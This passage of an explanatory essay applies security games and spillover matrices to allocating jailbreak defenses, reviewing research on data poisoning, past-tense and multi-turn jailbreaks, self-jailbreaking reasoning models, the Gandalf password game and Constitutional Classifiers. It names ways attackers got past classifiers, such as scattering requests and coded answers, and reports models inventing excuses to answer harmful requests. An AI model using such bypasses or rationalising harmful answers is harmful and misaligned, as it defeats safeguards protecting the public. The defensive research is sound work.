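The security-game approach looks more promising where the attacker can't simply retry. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using it at three stages of a language model's life. Their paper contains no experiments. As evidence that the approach works, they cite the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard deployments, which they say saved the US government over $100 million. One of their two sources for that claim is Farrow and von Winterfeldt's study.

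Kim and colleagues start with training data. Developers pay many people to compare a model's answers, then train the model toward the preferred answers. A dishonest annotator can corrupt some of these comparisons, and they cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of comparisons noticeably changed a model's behavior. In their game, the developer commits to a policy for auditing the data and the attacker chooses what to corrupt. The attacker won't know the whole policy but may learn which samples or annotators the developer tends to recheck. A policy that works against an attacker who knows all of it should also work against one who knows less.

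Data poisoning by an annotator fits the theory better than chatbot requests do, because the annotator has a job to lose and may have to corrupt many samples. If he corrupts 250 and auditors check a random 1% of all samples, they have a 92% chance of checking at least one of his. But they also have to recognize the sample as corrupt, and Kim and colleagues note that poisoning can succeed with innocent-looking data.

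The basic model also fits the case of the 250 samples poorly because it assumes that an attacker chooses one target with a known payoff. One corrupted sample may do nothing, while a few hundred together may do serious damage. Kim and colleagues name payoff estimation as a central difficulty. The developer would have to know how much each sample changes the trained model's behavior, even though the data are noisy, annotators may collude and the dataset keeps changing.

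The second proposal is for testing a new model before release. An organization has a limited number of human experts and weaker language models to test it in fields such as coding, medicine and law. The model may make more errors in coding, but an error in medicine may do more harm. The organization uses the game to decide how many testers to assign to each field, and the testers then use ordinary methods such as jailbreaking.

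In Kim and colleagues' game, the attacker can represent either people who exploit lightly tested fields or uncertainty about where the model fails. Uncertainty doesn't react to the testing schedule, so in the second case a good estimate of the average may be a better guide than the worst case. They also point out that there is no common way to describe what different testers can do. A doctor and an automatic test miss different errors, but the basic security game treats guards as interchangeable.

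In the third proposal, a company assigns tasks to its models, and an attacker looks for tasks assigned to weak models. The company would have to learn each model's risks during use, while those risks keep changing. This proposal is also the most exposed to attackers retrying without penalty, because the attacker is again a user sending requests.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Security games usually assume that the attacker always finds the best target. Quantal response, the model PROTECT uses, instead assumes that he is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that he chooses a target is proportional to e^(*λU*), where *U* is now his expected payoff there, given the odds that it is guarded, and *λ* measures how well he chooses. At *λ* = 0 he picks at random, and as *λ* grows he approaches a perfect best response.

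With the reviewer's best odds in the example, role-play and encoded text each give the attacker 3.75 points, and multi-turn escalation gives 2. An attacker with *λ* = 1 picks each of the first two 46% of the time and multi-turn escalation 8% of the time, so the expected harm falls slightly, to 3.61 points. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes against this schedule can only help the defender.

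They can hurt the defender when the two sides value targets differently. Suppose an unwatched success with encoded text does 12 points of harm but is still worth only 6 to the attacker. The same odds still make him indifferent between role-play, where the defender would lose 3.75, and encoded text, where it would lose 7.5. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker does what suits the defender, so it predicts a loss of 3.75. The attacker with *λ* = 1 tries the two equally often, and the loss is 5.3. Watching role-play 55% of the time and encoded text 45% reduces the loss to 4.8 by making the more harmful pattern clearly less attractive. Against a perfect attacker, though, the defender would lose 4.5 with the new odds instead of the predicted 3.75.

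*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in simulations of network security. A defender places decoys among 8 or 16 machines with real software flaws, and an attacker picks one machine to break into. The paper compares a plan made for a perfect attacker with plans made for quantal attackers, varying both the *λ* the defender assumed and the attacker's true *λ*. The quantal plans did better in all 144 comparisons.

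The size of the advantage varied widely. In the main game, it was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or less than 1%. The plan for a perfect attacker made five machines equally attractive to attack, on the assumption that the attacker would pick one that suited the defender. Simulated attackers spread out over all five, and the defender lost about half a point more than predicted. When the team scored the same flaws with an older system, the defender's losses differed much more among the equally attractive machines. With the plan for a perfect attacker, the predicted loss was 63, but the defender lost about 80. With a quantal plan, the expected loss was 65.5 against an attacker with *λ* = 2.

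Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 payoff settings. They rebuilt and rescaled the payoffs for each setting, and these percentages are hard to reconcile with margins below 1% in the main game, so it is safer to rely on the margins in points.

They then tested a single quantal plan, made for *λ* = 2, against 18 simulated attackers, most of whom followed other rules. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, about the same against 2, and 0.12 to 0.24 points worse against 4, all of whom usually or always made the best choice. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who picked whichever of his nearly equal options was worst for the defender.

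None of these attackers was a person, and none learned from one attack to the next. The team's typical values of *λ*, between 0.5 and 2, come from experiments with people playing games about physical security. Jailbreakers who share what works, or who run automated searches, may choose much better than those players did. A developer who doesn't know *λ* can still protect against the larger errors by guarding the most harmful of the patterns that its plan leaves equally attractive somewhat more than the standard solution recommends.

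## Choosing training attacks when one kind of training affects another

The minimax calculation assumed that effort on one attack pattern doesn't affect defenses against the others. This is rarely true of safety training, because every example changes the same model. Training a model to refuse role-play requests might make it warier of conversations that drift toward a harmful topic, but it might also make the model worse at noticing a request hidden in a cipher. These effects are called spillover, and they can change where effort should go.

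### A matrix of side effects

A developer can record spillovers in a matrix, with a row for each pattern to train against and a column for each pattern attackers can use. Each entry is the number of units of protection that one unit of effort on the row's pattern adds against the column's pattern. In the running example, suppose each unit of effort on role-play also adds half a unit of protection against multi-turn escalation and removes a quarter of a unit against encoded text.

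| One unit of effort on | Role-play | Encoded text | Multi-turn escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-turn escalation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If *aᵢⱼ* is the entry in row *i* and column *j*, pattern *j* starts at a success rate of *pⱼ* and ends at

*pⱼ* × (1/2)^(*a₁ⱼx₁* + … + *aₙⱼxₙ*).

The old minimax plan assigned 1.72 units to role-play, 1.14 to encoded text and 0.14 to multi-turn escalation, and was supposed to bring the success rate of all three to 18.2%. With these spillovers, training on role-play cancels 0.43 of the units assigned to encoded text, so encoded text succeeds 24.5% of the time. The success rate of multi-turn escalation falls to 10%, but this doesn't help the developer because attackers would use encoded text anyway.

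The best plan puts 1.59 of the 3 units into role-play, 1.41 into encoded text, and none into multi-turn escalation. This split equalizes the final rates for role-play and encoded text at 19.9%. Spillover alone brings multi-turn escalation to 11.5%.

No other plan is better, as can be shown by considering attackers who use role-play in five ninths of their attempts and encoded text in the rest. A little more effort on role-play helps against the role-play attempts but hurts against the encoded text, for a net effect of 5/9 − 1/4 × 4/9, or 4/9. A little more effort on encoded text also has a net effect of 4/9, and effort on multi-turn escalation has none. Moving effort around therefore can't lower the average success rate of this mix below 19.9%. The highest success rate is at least as high as the average, so it can't fall below 19.9% under any plan.

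In this example, spillover raises the worst case above the 18.2% it would be without any, even though the helpful spillover is twice as large as the harmful one. This happens because the helpful spillover affects a pattern that was already weak, while the harmful one affects a pattern that attackers want to use. If the two spillovers were swapped, the best plan would hold every pattern to 16.3%.

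A developer who isn't sure that the spillovers exist can compare the two mistakes. Ignoring spillovers that exist raises the worst case by 4.6 percentage points, from 19.9% to 24.5%. Planning for them when they don't exist raises it by 1.8 points, from 18.2% to 20%, because multi-turn escalation then gets no protection. The developer should plan for spillovers if they are more than about 28% likely.

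With spillovers, the best plan can be to train mainly against the least dangerous pattern. Suppose that, instead of the effects in the matrix above, each unit spent on multi-turn escalation adds 0.75 units of protection against each of the other two patterns. The best plan then puts 2.42 units into multi-turn escalation and 0.58 into role-play, and holds attackers to 11.4%. Multi-turn escalation ends at 3.8%, far below the other two, whereas under the earlier rule every pattern that gets effort ends at the common level.

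For a longer list, the developer can take the logarithm of each success rate, which turns it into a weighted sum of the efforts. Minimizing the largest of these sums with a fixed budget is a linear program. Standard software can solve it quickly even for hundreds of patterns, but measuring the entries is much harder.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first studied spillover between attacks in detail on image classifiers. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel of an image, but each only slightly. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 attack limits the sum of the squared changes and falls between the two. The usual defense, adversarial training, attacks each training image and trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

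Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested classifiers on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier still labeled correctly. In the last column, an image counts only if the classifier labeled it correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks | All three |
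|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All, average loss | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All, maximum loss | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The first four rows are a measured spillover matrix. Training against ℓ1 attacks helped a great deal against ℓ2 attacks, and vice versa, but neither helped against ℓ∞ attacks. If defenses didn't interfere with each other, a single classifier could at best reach 71.8% against all three, which is the ℓ2 specialist's score against its own attack. The highest score a single classifier reached against all three was 52.4%.

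The last two rows differ in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose the loss for one image is 0.2 under the first attack, 0.5 under the second and 2.0 under the third. Average-loss training uses all three altered images and reduces the mean, 0.9. Maximum-loss training uses only the third image and reduces the 2.0. The average loss suits attacks that arrive in equal shares regardless of the defense, and the maximum loss suits an attacker who picks the best attack for each image. Such an attacker is stronger than one who must use one pattern for all requests.

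Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, a classifier predicts a plus or minus label from one strong clue, which is usually right, and many weak clues, each of which favors the right answer only slightly. An ℓ∞ attack is too small to reverse the strong clue but can reverse every weak one. An ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong clue but not all the weak ones.

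Now take a plus example after the ℓ∞ attack and a minus example after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong clue points to plus and the weak clues point to minus. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its average accuracy against the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A developer facing two such patterns could only move the risk from one to the other. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complicated than this task, so the proof shows that such conflicts can exist, but not that they occur between jailbreak patterns.

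The trade-off between resisting ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was milder on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs. Classifiers trained separately against each attack reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, so a single classifier without any trade-off could have reached 66.2% against both. Maximum-loss training reached 61.1% against both. Spillover was also lopsided. Training against ℓ1 attacks raised accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from zero to 53.4%, but training against ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy against ℓ1 attacks only to 16.4%. A developer who measures how role-play training affects defense against encoded text therefore can't assume that encoded-text training has the same effect on defense against role-play.

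Part of the poor result on MNIST came from the training attacks. They follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels increase the loss fastest. Some classifiers learned to ignore small pixel values, which left no gradient to follow even though successful attacks existed. The classifier trained only on ℓ∞ attacks scored 78.1% against a gradient-following ℓ2 attack and 14.0% against one that doesn't use gradients. A developer who ran only the first test would have entered a large, false spillover in the matrix.

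Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a weakness in maximum-loss training too. Maximum-loss training searches for the best attack of each type separately, then keeps the strongest, and the separate searches often miss the true worst case. Their method runs a single search over all types. At each step, it computes one candidate change for each type, keeps the one with the highest loss, and continues from there. The classifier then trains on the resulting image.

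They compared the methods on CIFAR10, again by the percentage of correct labels:

| Training | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Average loss | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Maximum loss | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Worst-case search | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Average-loss training did slightly better than the worst-case search against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but 5.5 points worse against ℓ∞ attacks, the most dangerous type. Like a minimax plan, the worst-case search had slightly worse results where the classifier was strong and a larger gain where it was weak. It also did better than the ℓ2 specialist against ℓ2 attacks, so the best training against one pattern may include examples of other patterns.

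On MNIST, the worst-case search reached 58.4% accuracy against all three attack types, compared with 42.1% for maximum-loss training and 34.9% for average-loss training. On CIFAR10, average-loss training did better than maximum-loss training. Aiming at the worst case therefore isn't enough if the training can't find it. The 42.1% is about 10 points below what Tramèr and Boneh reported for maximum-loss training on MNIST, so the size of the improvement depends on the details of training and testing. Maini and colleagues found the older method hard to tune, and only a tenth of the settings they tried exceeded 40%.

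Later researchers looked for faster training, since Tramèr and Boneh's methods take proportionally longer with every attack type added. *RAMP* (2024) describes a shortcut that Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, in which a developer takes a classifier trained against one type of attack and fine-tunes it on another. *RAMP*'s own method reached 44.6% accuracy on CIFAR10 against all its types of attack. That figure isn't comparable with the 47.0% from the worst-case search, because *RAMP* used a different test, a suite of attacks called AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 26.1% against attacks left out of training.

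### Transfer between kinds of jailbreak

Refusal training in language models sometimes fails to protect against a trivial change of wording. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests as questions about how people used to do the same thing. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 88% after up to 20 past-tense rewordings. The repeated attempts may explain some of that rise, but ordinary refusal training had little spillover to past-tense requests. Future-tense rewordings were less effective as attacks. When the researchers added past-tense examples to the training data of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it learned to refuse past-tense requests.

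*MixAT* (2025) comes closest to a measured spillover matrix for jailbreaks. It compares versions of Zephyr 7B, a small open model, trained against paraphrased requests, optimized suffixes, or mixtures of attacks. Some of the training also used continuous attacks, which alter the numbers a model uses to represent words rather than the words themselves. These attacks are much quicker to compute, but the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real text. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

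| Trained against | Paraphrases succeed | Suffixes succeed | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Suffixes | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases and continuous attacks, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Continuous attacks, mostly on top of paraphrases | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
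| The same, plus suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training against only paraphrases or only suffixes nearly eliminated the attack used in training but weakened the other only slightly. In both cases, an attacker who could try every attack in the test still succeeded on 77.5% of requests. The two rows aren't a perfectly controlled comparison, because other researchers had trained the suffix model with a different method.

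These rates can be converted to matrix entries by measuring each drop in halvings. Paraphrase training cut the success rate of paraphrases by 5.1 halvings (from 87.5% to 2.5%) and that of suffixes by 0.6 (from 85% to 55%). If its effect on paraphrases counts as 1, its spillover onto suffixes is 0.12. This estimate is rough, because all the rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 test requests, and one more successful paraphrase would then raise it to 0.15.

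The mixtures did much better. Training with continuous attacks on top of paraphrases cut the success rate of suffix attacks to 12.5%, although the model had never trained on suffixes. This resembles the worst-case search for images because the attack starts from a paraphrase and keeps searching. The separate version never combines the two. The combined version also let through fewer attacks overall and answered more of the harmless questions. Adding suffixes to the training halved the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, but it took about eight times as much computation and made the model refuse more harmless questions.

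The matrix can include a column for over-refusal, so that the developer sees how each kind of training affects honest users. The model trained on suffixes refused two thirds of the harmless questions, while the one trained on paraphrases refused 6%, even though at least one attack still worked on 77.5% of requests for both models. The effect also depends on the model being trained. After the combined training, Zephyr answered 74% of the harmless questions, but Llama 3 8B answered only 40%.

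*MixAT* also contains an example of harmful spillover. One defense adds a fixed, optimized text to every prompt. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 47.5% to 15%, but the success rate rose from 47.5% to 60% for suffixes and from 82.5% to 100% for human-written jailbreaks. With so few requests, the rise for suffixes could be chance, but the rise for human-written jailbreaks is less likely to be. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have seen a clear improvement.

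Protection against single messages also seems to carry over poorly to longer conversations. *M2S* (2025) cites work by Li and colleagues in which people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that had held automated single-message attacks below 10%. The extra turns may not explain the whole gap, because people wrote the multi-turn attacks and programs wrote the single messages. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares automated single messages with conversations about the same harmful aims. Even the kinds of harm with the lowest success rates in single messages had higher rates in six-turn conversations. However, *MultiBreak* grouped the conversations by how many turns they had needed to succeed, which may favor the longer ones.

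Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on one example per strategy, and it also blocked most unseen variants. This seems to contradict all this, but the variants were close relatives of the attacks it had seen, and the defense was a separate filter. A set of text-matching rules cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after one example of each strategy, but lost much more of its effect on unseen variants than the classifier did. Spillover therefore depends on the defense as well as the attacks, and a matrix measured for a filter doesn't apply to safety training.

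Training unrelated to safety can have the largest spillover. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that had been trained, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, to write out their reasoning before answering. When given the requests in a standard test without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% before this training and to 60% to 95% afterward. The trained models could still classify nearly all the requests as unsafe when asked, but in their reasoning they often made up an excuse to answer, such as that the user might be a security professional.

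Yong and Bach then retrained one of these models on its 1,000 science and mathematics problems with as few as 50 safety examples added. It refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. The matrix should therefore include a row for ordinary training. Adding a small amount of safety data to that training may help more than using the same data to train against one more kind of jailbreak.

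### Valuing attacks by what training on them achieves

If an attack's value for training depends on its row in the matrix, its success rate is a poor guide to that value. Zhou and colleagues tested this with A-MESS, their method for choosing training attacks. They define the utility of a set of attacks as the safety score of the system that results from using that set for defense. A developer can measure this utility by building the defended system and testing it on new attacks, without knowing why attacks work.

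They began with ten kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B. They used in-context defense, which puts examples of attacks and proper refusals into the prompt for the model to imitate, rather than retraining the model. For each kind of attack, they measured its success against the undefended model, then the utility of a defense built from that attack alone.

The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Optimized suffixes, the most successful attack, ranked seventh in utility (0.846). Telling the model not to refuse ranked first (0.904), and role-play ranked second (0.890) even though it never succeeded. A developer who trained only against successful attacks would have left out role-play.

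This result is suggestive but imprecise, because with ten attacks a correlation of 0.215 is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. First and seventh place differ by only 0.058 in utility, so much of the reordering involves small differences. The role-play case is more convincing, because an attack that never worked still produced one of the better defenses. This can happen when a row of the matrix has large entries for other patterns.

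Choosing several attacks is harder because the model may learn the same thing from two of them. Suppose the safety score is 0.2 without a defense, 0.6 after training on either of two attacks, and 0.7 after training on both. Each attack adds 0.4 if the developer trains on it first and 0.1 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages an attack's contribution over every possible order, so each attack here gets 0.25. Zhou and colleagues compute this value for every attack, but they find that picking the attacks with the highest individual values often misses the best set.

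A-MESS therefore searches for sets directly. The simpler version measures each attack alone, keeps the best, then tries adding each of the others. With ten attacks, finding a pair this way takes 19 measurements, and a set of four takes 34. The other version measures a sample of sets and trains a small model to predict the utility of the rest.

They tested both on Ministral 3 8B, again with in-context defense. They calculated utility by giving 80% of the weight to a score for reducing attack success and 20% to a score for answering harmless questions. Without a defense, utility was 0.196.

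| Choice of attacks | Utility with two attacks | Utility with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five sets | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Highest utility when used alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| A-MESS, either version | 0.854 | 0.940 |

With two attacks, the pair with the highest success rates did worse than the average random pair. Choosing by success rate worked much better with four attacks, and three of the four chosen were also in the A-MESS set. The attacks that were best for training individually did badly together in both cases, which is evidence that a matrix of separate effects can miss important interactions. The random sets of four also scored lower than the random pairs. Extra examples may have interfered with each other, but five sets are too few to be sure.

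The utility formula is somewhat suspect, since a system that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 0.8. But over-refusal alone can't explain the gap between 0.854 and 0.572. To score 0.854, the A-MESS pair must have removed at least 82% of attack success, even if it caused no over-refusal. The most successful pair can't have removed more than 71%, even if its system refused every harmless question.

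All three models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Zhou and colleagues used real training only on Qwen2.5 7B, to test how well they could predict utility. After measuring 150 sets of attacks, they predicted the utility of a new set with an average error of 0.066. They didn't compare success rates with utility there, so we don't know whether role-play would also be a valuable attack to train on.

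Utility is also an average over the test attacks, so a set of training attacks could score well even if it left the model highly vulnerable to one pattern, which an adaptive attacker would then use. But A-MESS can use any score the developer can measure, so the developer could replace the average with the highest success rate of any pattern, plus a penalty for over-refusal. The search would then look for the minimax plan without needing a matrix. It is unknown how well this would work, because the highest of several rates is noisier than their average and may be harder to predict.

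### Filling in the matrix

The direct way to measure spillovers is to train one model per pattern and test each on every pattern, so that each run gives a full row of results. Ten patterns take 11 training runs, one for each pattern and one without extra training. That is far fewer than the 150 measured sets behind the prediction for Qwen.

A developer can also train on everything except one pattern, then test on all of them. *TAP* (2026) does this with groups of harmful requests, leaving one group at a time out of the training data. This measures whether the rest of the training protects against the omitted pattern. The results can mislead when training on either of two patterns gives the same protection. Leaving out one makes little difference because the other is still in the training data, so a developer might wrongly conclude that neither is needed and drop both.

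*TAP* also checked how closely its test requests resembled its training requests. Without such a check, memorization can be mistaken for spillover. The researchers had included one public test set in their training data, so all 100 of its harmful requests were near copies of training examples, and they didn't count it as a test on unseen material. In another set, only 26 of 313 requests were that similar.

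The matrix may be simpler than its size suggests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares the success of 11 attacks on nine models and finds that three underlying factors account for 96% of the variation. If many attacks exploit the same few weaknesses, a developer could measure the effects of a few kinds of training and estimate the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because a comparison of nine models could have found at most eight factors, so finding three is less of a simplification than it seems. The models also differed in many ways other than the attacks they had trained on, so attacks that succeed on the same models may not be weakened by the same training.

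A matrix is also accurate only near the training mixture at which the developer measured it. The first hundred role-play examples may help against multi-turn escalation while the next thousand add nothing, and the sets chosen by A-MESS show that attacks can have different effects together than separately. After computing a plan, the developer should train one model on the planned mixture and test it against every pattern, including those that got no effort. In the running example, if encoded text succeeded 26% of the time instead of the predicted 19.9%, the harm done by role-play training would be about 0.49 units per unit of effort instead of 0.25. With that entry corrected, the best plan would move about 0.15 units of effort from role-play to encoded text, and both attacks would succeed 22.1% of the time.

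## Weighing fixes for single patterns against defenses that cover all of them

A developer can respond to a jailbreak with a patch that blocks one attack pattern, or put the effort into a broad defense meant to work against any pattern. A classifier that checks the model's answers is a broad defense. Role-play and encoded text disguise a request in different ways, but if both produce the same weapon instructions, a classifier that detects those instructions can stop both.

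### When the broad defense is worth buying

Suppose the developer in the running example can also use a broad defense, which takes *b* units to halve every pattern's success rate. A patch takes 1 unit to halve one pattern's rate. If *k* patterns are tied as the worst, the developer has to weaken all of them to make the attacker worse off, so halving their rates takes *k* units of patching or *b* units of the broad defense. The broad defense is therefore worth using once at least *b* patterns are tied.

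With *b* = 2, the developer starts by patching role-play, which has the highest rate. After 0.58 units, role-play is level with encoded text at 40%. The remaining 2.42 units go to the broad defense, which halves every rate 1.21 times. Role-play and encoded text end at 17.3%, compared with 18.2% under the best plan without a broad defense, and multi-turn escalation ends at 8.7%.

No other plan has a lower worst case. Each unit provides at most one halving across role-play and encoded text combined, either by halving one rate or by dividing both by √2. Three units therefore provide at most 1.5 halvings per pattern on average, which lowers the geometric mean of the two rates from 49.0% to 17.3%. The higher of the two rates can't be below their geometric mean.

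The gain is small because there are few patterns. With 30 patterns that each succeed 40% of the time, 3 units of the broad defense lower each success rate to 14.1%, compared with 37.3% for patches.

In practice, broad defenses weaken some patterns more than others. A developer who has measured a spillover matrix can add a broad defense to it as one more row and solve the same linear program.

### Patterns missing from the list, and failures that hit every pattern

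When exactly *b* patterns are tied, patches and the broad defense are equally good, so a second plan also reaches 17.3%. It patches role-play and encoded text down to 20% and puts only the last 0.42 units into the broad defense. The two plans differ greatly if attackers use an unlisted pattern or find a way around the broad defense. The table adds an unlisted fourth pattern, which succeeds 35% of the time against an undefended model. The last column shows the worst listed pattern's success rate if attackers get around the broad defense.

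| Plan | Worst listed pattern | Unlisted pattern | Worst listed pattern after a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 18.2% | 35% | 18.2% |
| 2.58 units on patches, 0.42 on the broad defense | 17.3% | 30.3% | 20% |
| 0.58 units on patches, 2.42 on the broad defense | 17.3% | 15.2% | 40% |
| Broad defense only | 21.2% | 12.4% | 60% |

Patches do nothing against the unlisted pattern unless their effects spill over to it, so an attacker who finds it gets 35%. Spending more of the budget on the broad defense makes the gap in the list matter less. But bypassing the broad defense removes its protection from every pattern at once, whereas a failed patch exposes only one.

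The developer therefore has to judge how complete the list is and how likely a bypass is. The plan with 2.42 units of broad defense beats pure patching only when the chance of a bypass is below about 4% if the list is complete, or below about 78% if attackers know the fourth pattern. With a complete list, the plan with 0.42 units beats pure patching up to a 32% chance of a bypass, but it gives little protection if the list is incomplete.

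### False refusals as a second budget

All these plans count only successful attacks, and by that measure the best model is one that refuses every request. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, make the same point and propose maximizing a weighted sum instead,

(1 − *λ*) × *Q* + *λ* × *R*,

where *Q* is the share of attackers who fail, *R* is the share of legitimate users who finish without being blocked, and *λ* is the weight on usability. Refusing everything scores 1 − *λ*. A defense that stops 90% of attackers and serves 95% of users does better only if *λ* is above 9.5%, so a developer who worries mostly about attacks could still end up with a useless model. A cap on false refusals rules that out directly.

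Suppose each unit of patching makes the model refuse 0.1% of legitimate requests, and each unit of the broad defense makes it refuse 0.2%. Under the plan with 2.42 units of broad defense, the model then refuses 0.54% of legitimate requests.

- With a cap of 0.4%, the developer can afford only 1 unit of the broad defense. Two units of patches make up the difference, and the worst listed pattern stays at 17.3%, but the unlisted one rises from 15.2% to 24.7%.
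- With a cap of 0.3%, the best plan is patches only, at 18.2%.
- With a cap of 0.2%, the developer can use only 2 units, both on patches. The worst case is 24.5%, and the third unit stays unspent.

The rule about tied patterns also applies to this second budget, with a different *b*. Halving every pattern once with the broad defense refuses 0.4% of legitimate requests, as many as four patches do. A defense that takes little effort can therefore still be the wrong choice if the limit on refusals is reached first.

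A classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, determines how much of the refusal budget it uses. *CT0* (2026) reports results for one classifier on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resemble them. At one threshold, it missed 11.1% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it missed 4.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. Of these two thresholds, a developer who allows at most 10% of the harmless requests to be flagged could use only the higher one, which misses more than twice as many attacks. The rates for harmless requests are imprecise because they are based on only 14 and 34 flagged requests.

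A cap is also of little use until the developer specifies whose requests count toward it. Pfister and colleagues measured usability on 1,000 ordinary prompts and on 60 legitimate prompts written to look suspicious, and the two results differed widely for most defenses. Defenses can also harm users without causing refusals. Adding a long protective instruction to the model's prompt made its answers to ordinary users shorter and changed their content, even when the model refused nothing.

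The attack data come from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In a randomized version, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. They faced three defenses, first separately and then together: a filter for telltale words, a second model call that checked the exchange for malicious behavior, and the long protective instruction. Everyone who reached the combined level had beaten each defense alone, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the task.

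The defenses missed different attacks. When the team replayed players' final prompts, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three. This is a reason to combine different kinds of defenses, since bypassing one then exposes less. But blocking whatever any of them flags also combines their false refusals, and the best rule for combining the defenses depended on *λ*.

Ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all three defenses, but it also locked out some legitimate users. The game Pfister and colleagues used covers only password theft, and their measure leaves out how much computing the defenses use, so the results are better evidence for combining defenses than for any particular combination.

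### Classifiers that read the conversation

The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a broad defense in use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what is and isn't allowed. A language model wrote training examples from the rules, and the team varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak methods. The team then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the protected model writes them. The second classifier can stop an answer partway through.

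The team had first tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but the protection didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

A prototype guarded Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a contest with prizes of up to $15,000. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful questions in a field. None of the successful attacks used the best-known universal jailbreaks. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was tested with almost no limit on refusals.

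For the next version, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals under fixed caps, such as an increase of 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations. The success rate of jailbreaks unlike those in training fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, the subject these classifiers guarded. The attacks in this test were composed automatically, so it provides weaker evidence than the contest about people who adapt.

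*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers adapted to get past the older design. Some scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Both methods exploited the separation between the two classifiers, so attackers could use them to ask for many different things.

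The team's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more computing than the older system. To reduce that, they put a smaller classifier in front, which sent about a tenth of the traffic on to the exchange classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of values the guarded model already computes. It takes almost no extra computing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

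| System | Computing, older system = 100 | Serious flaws found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

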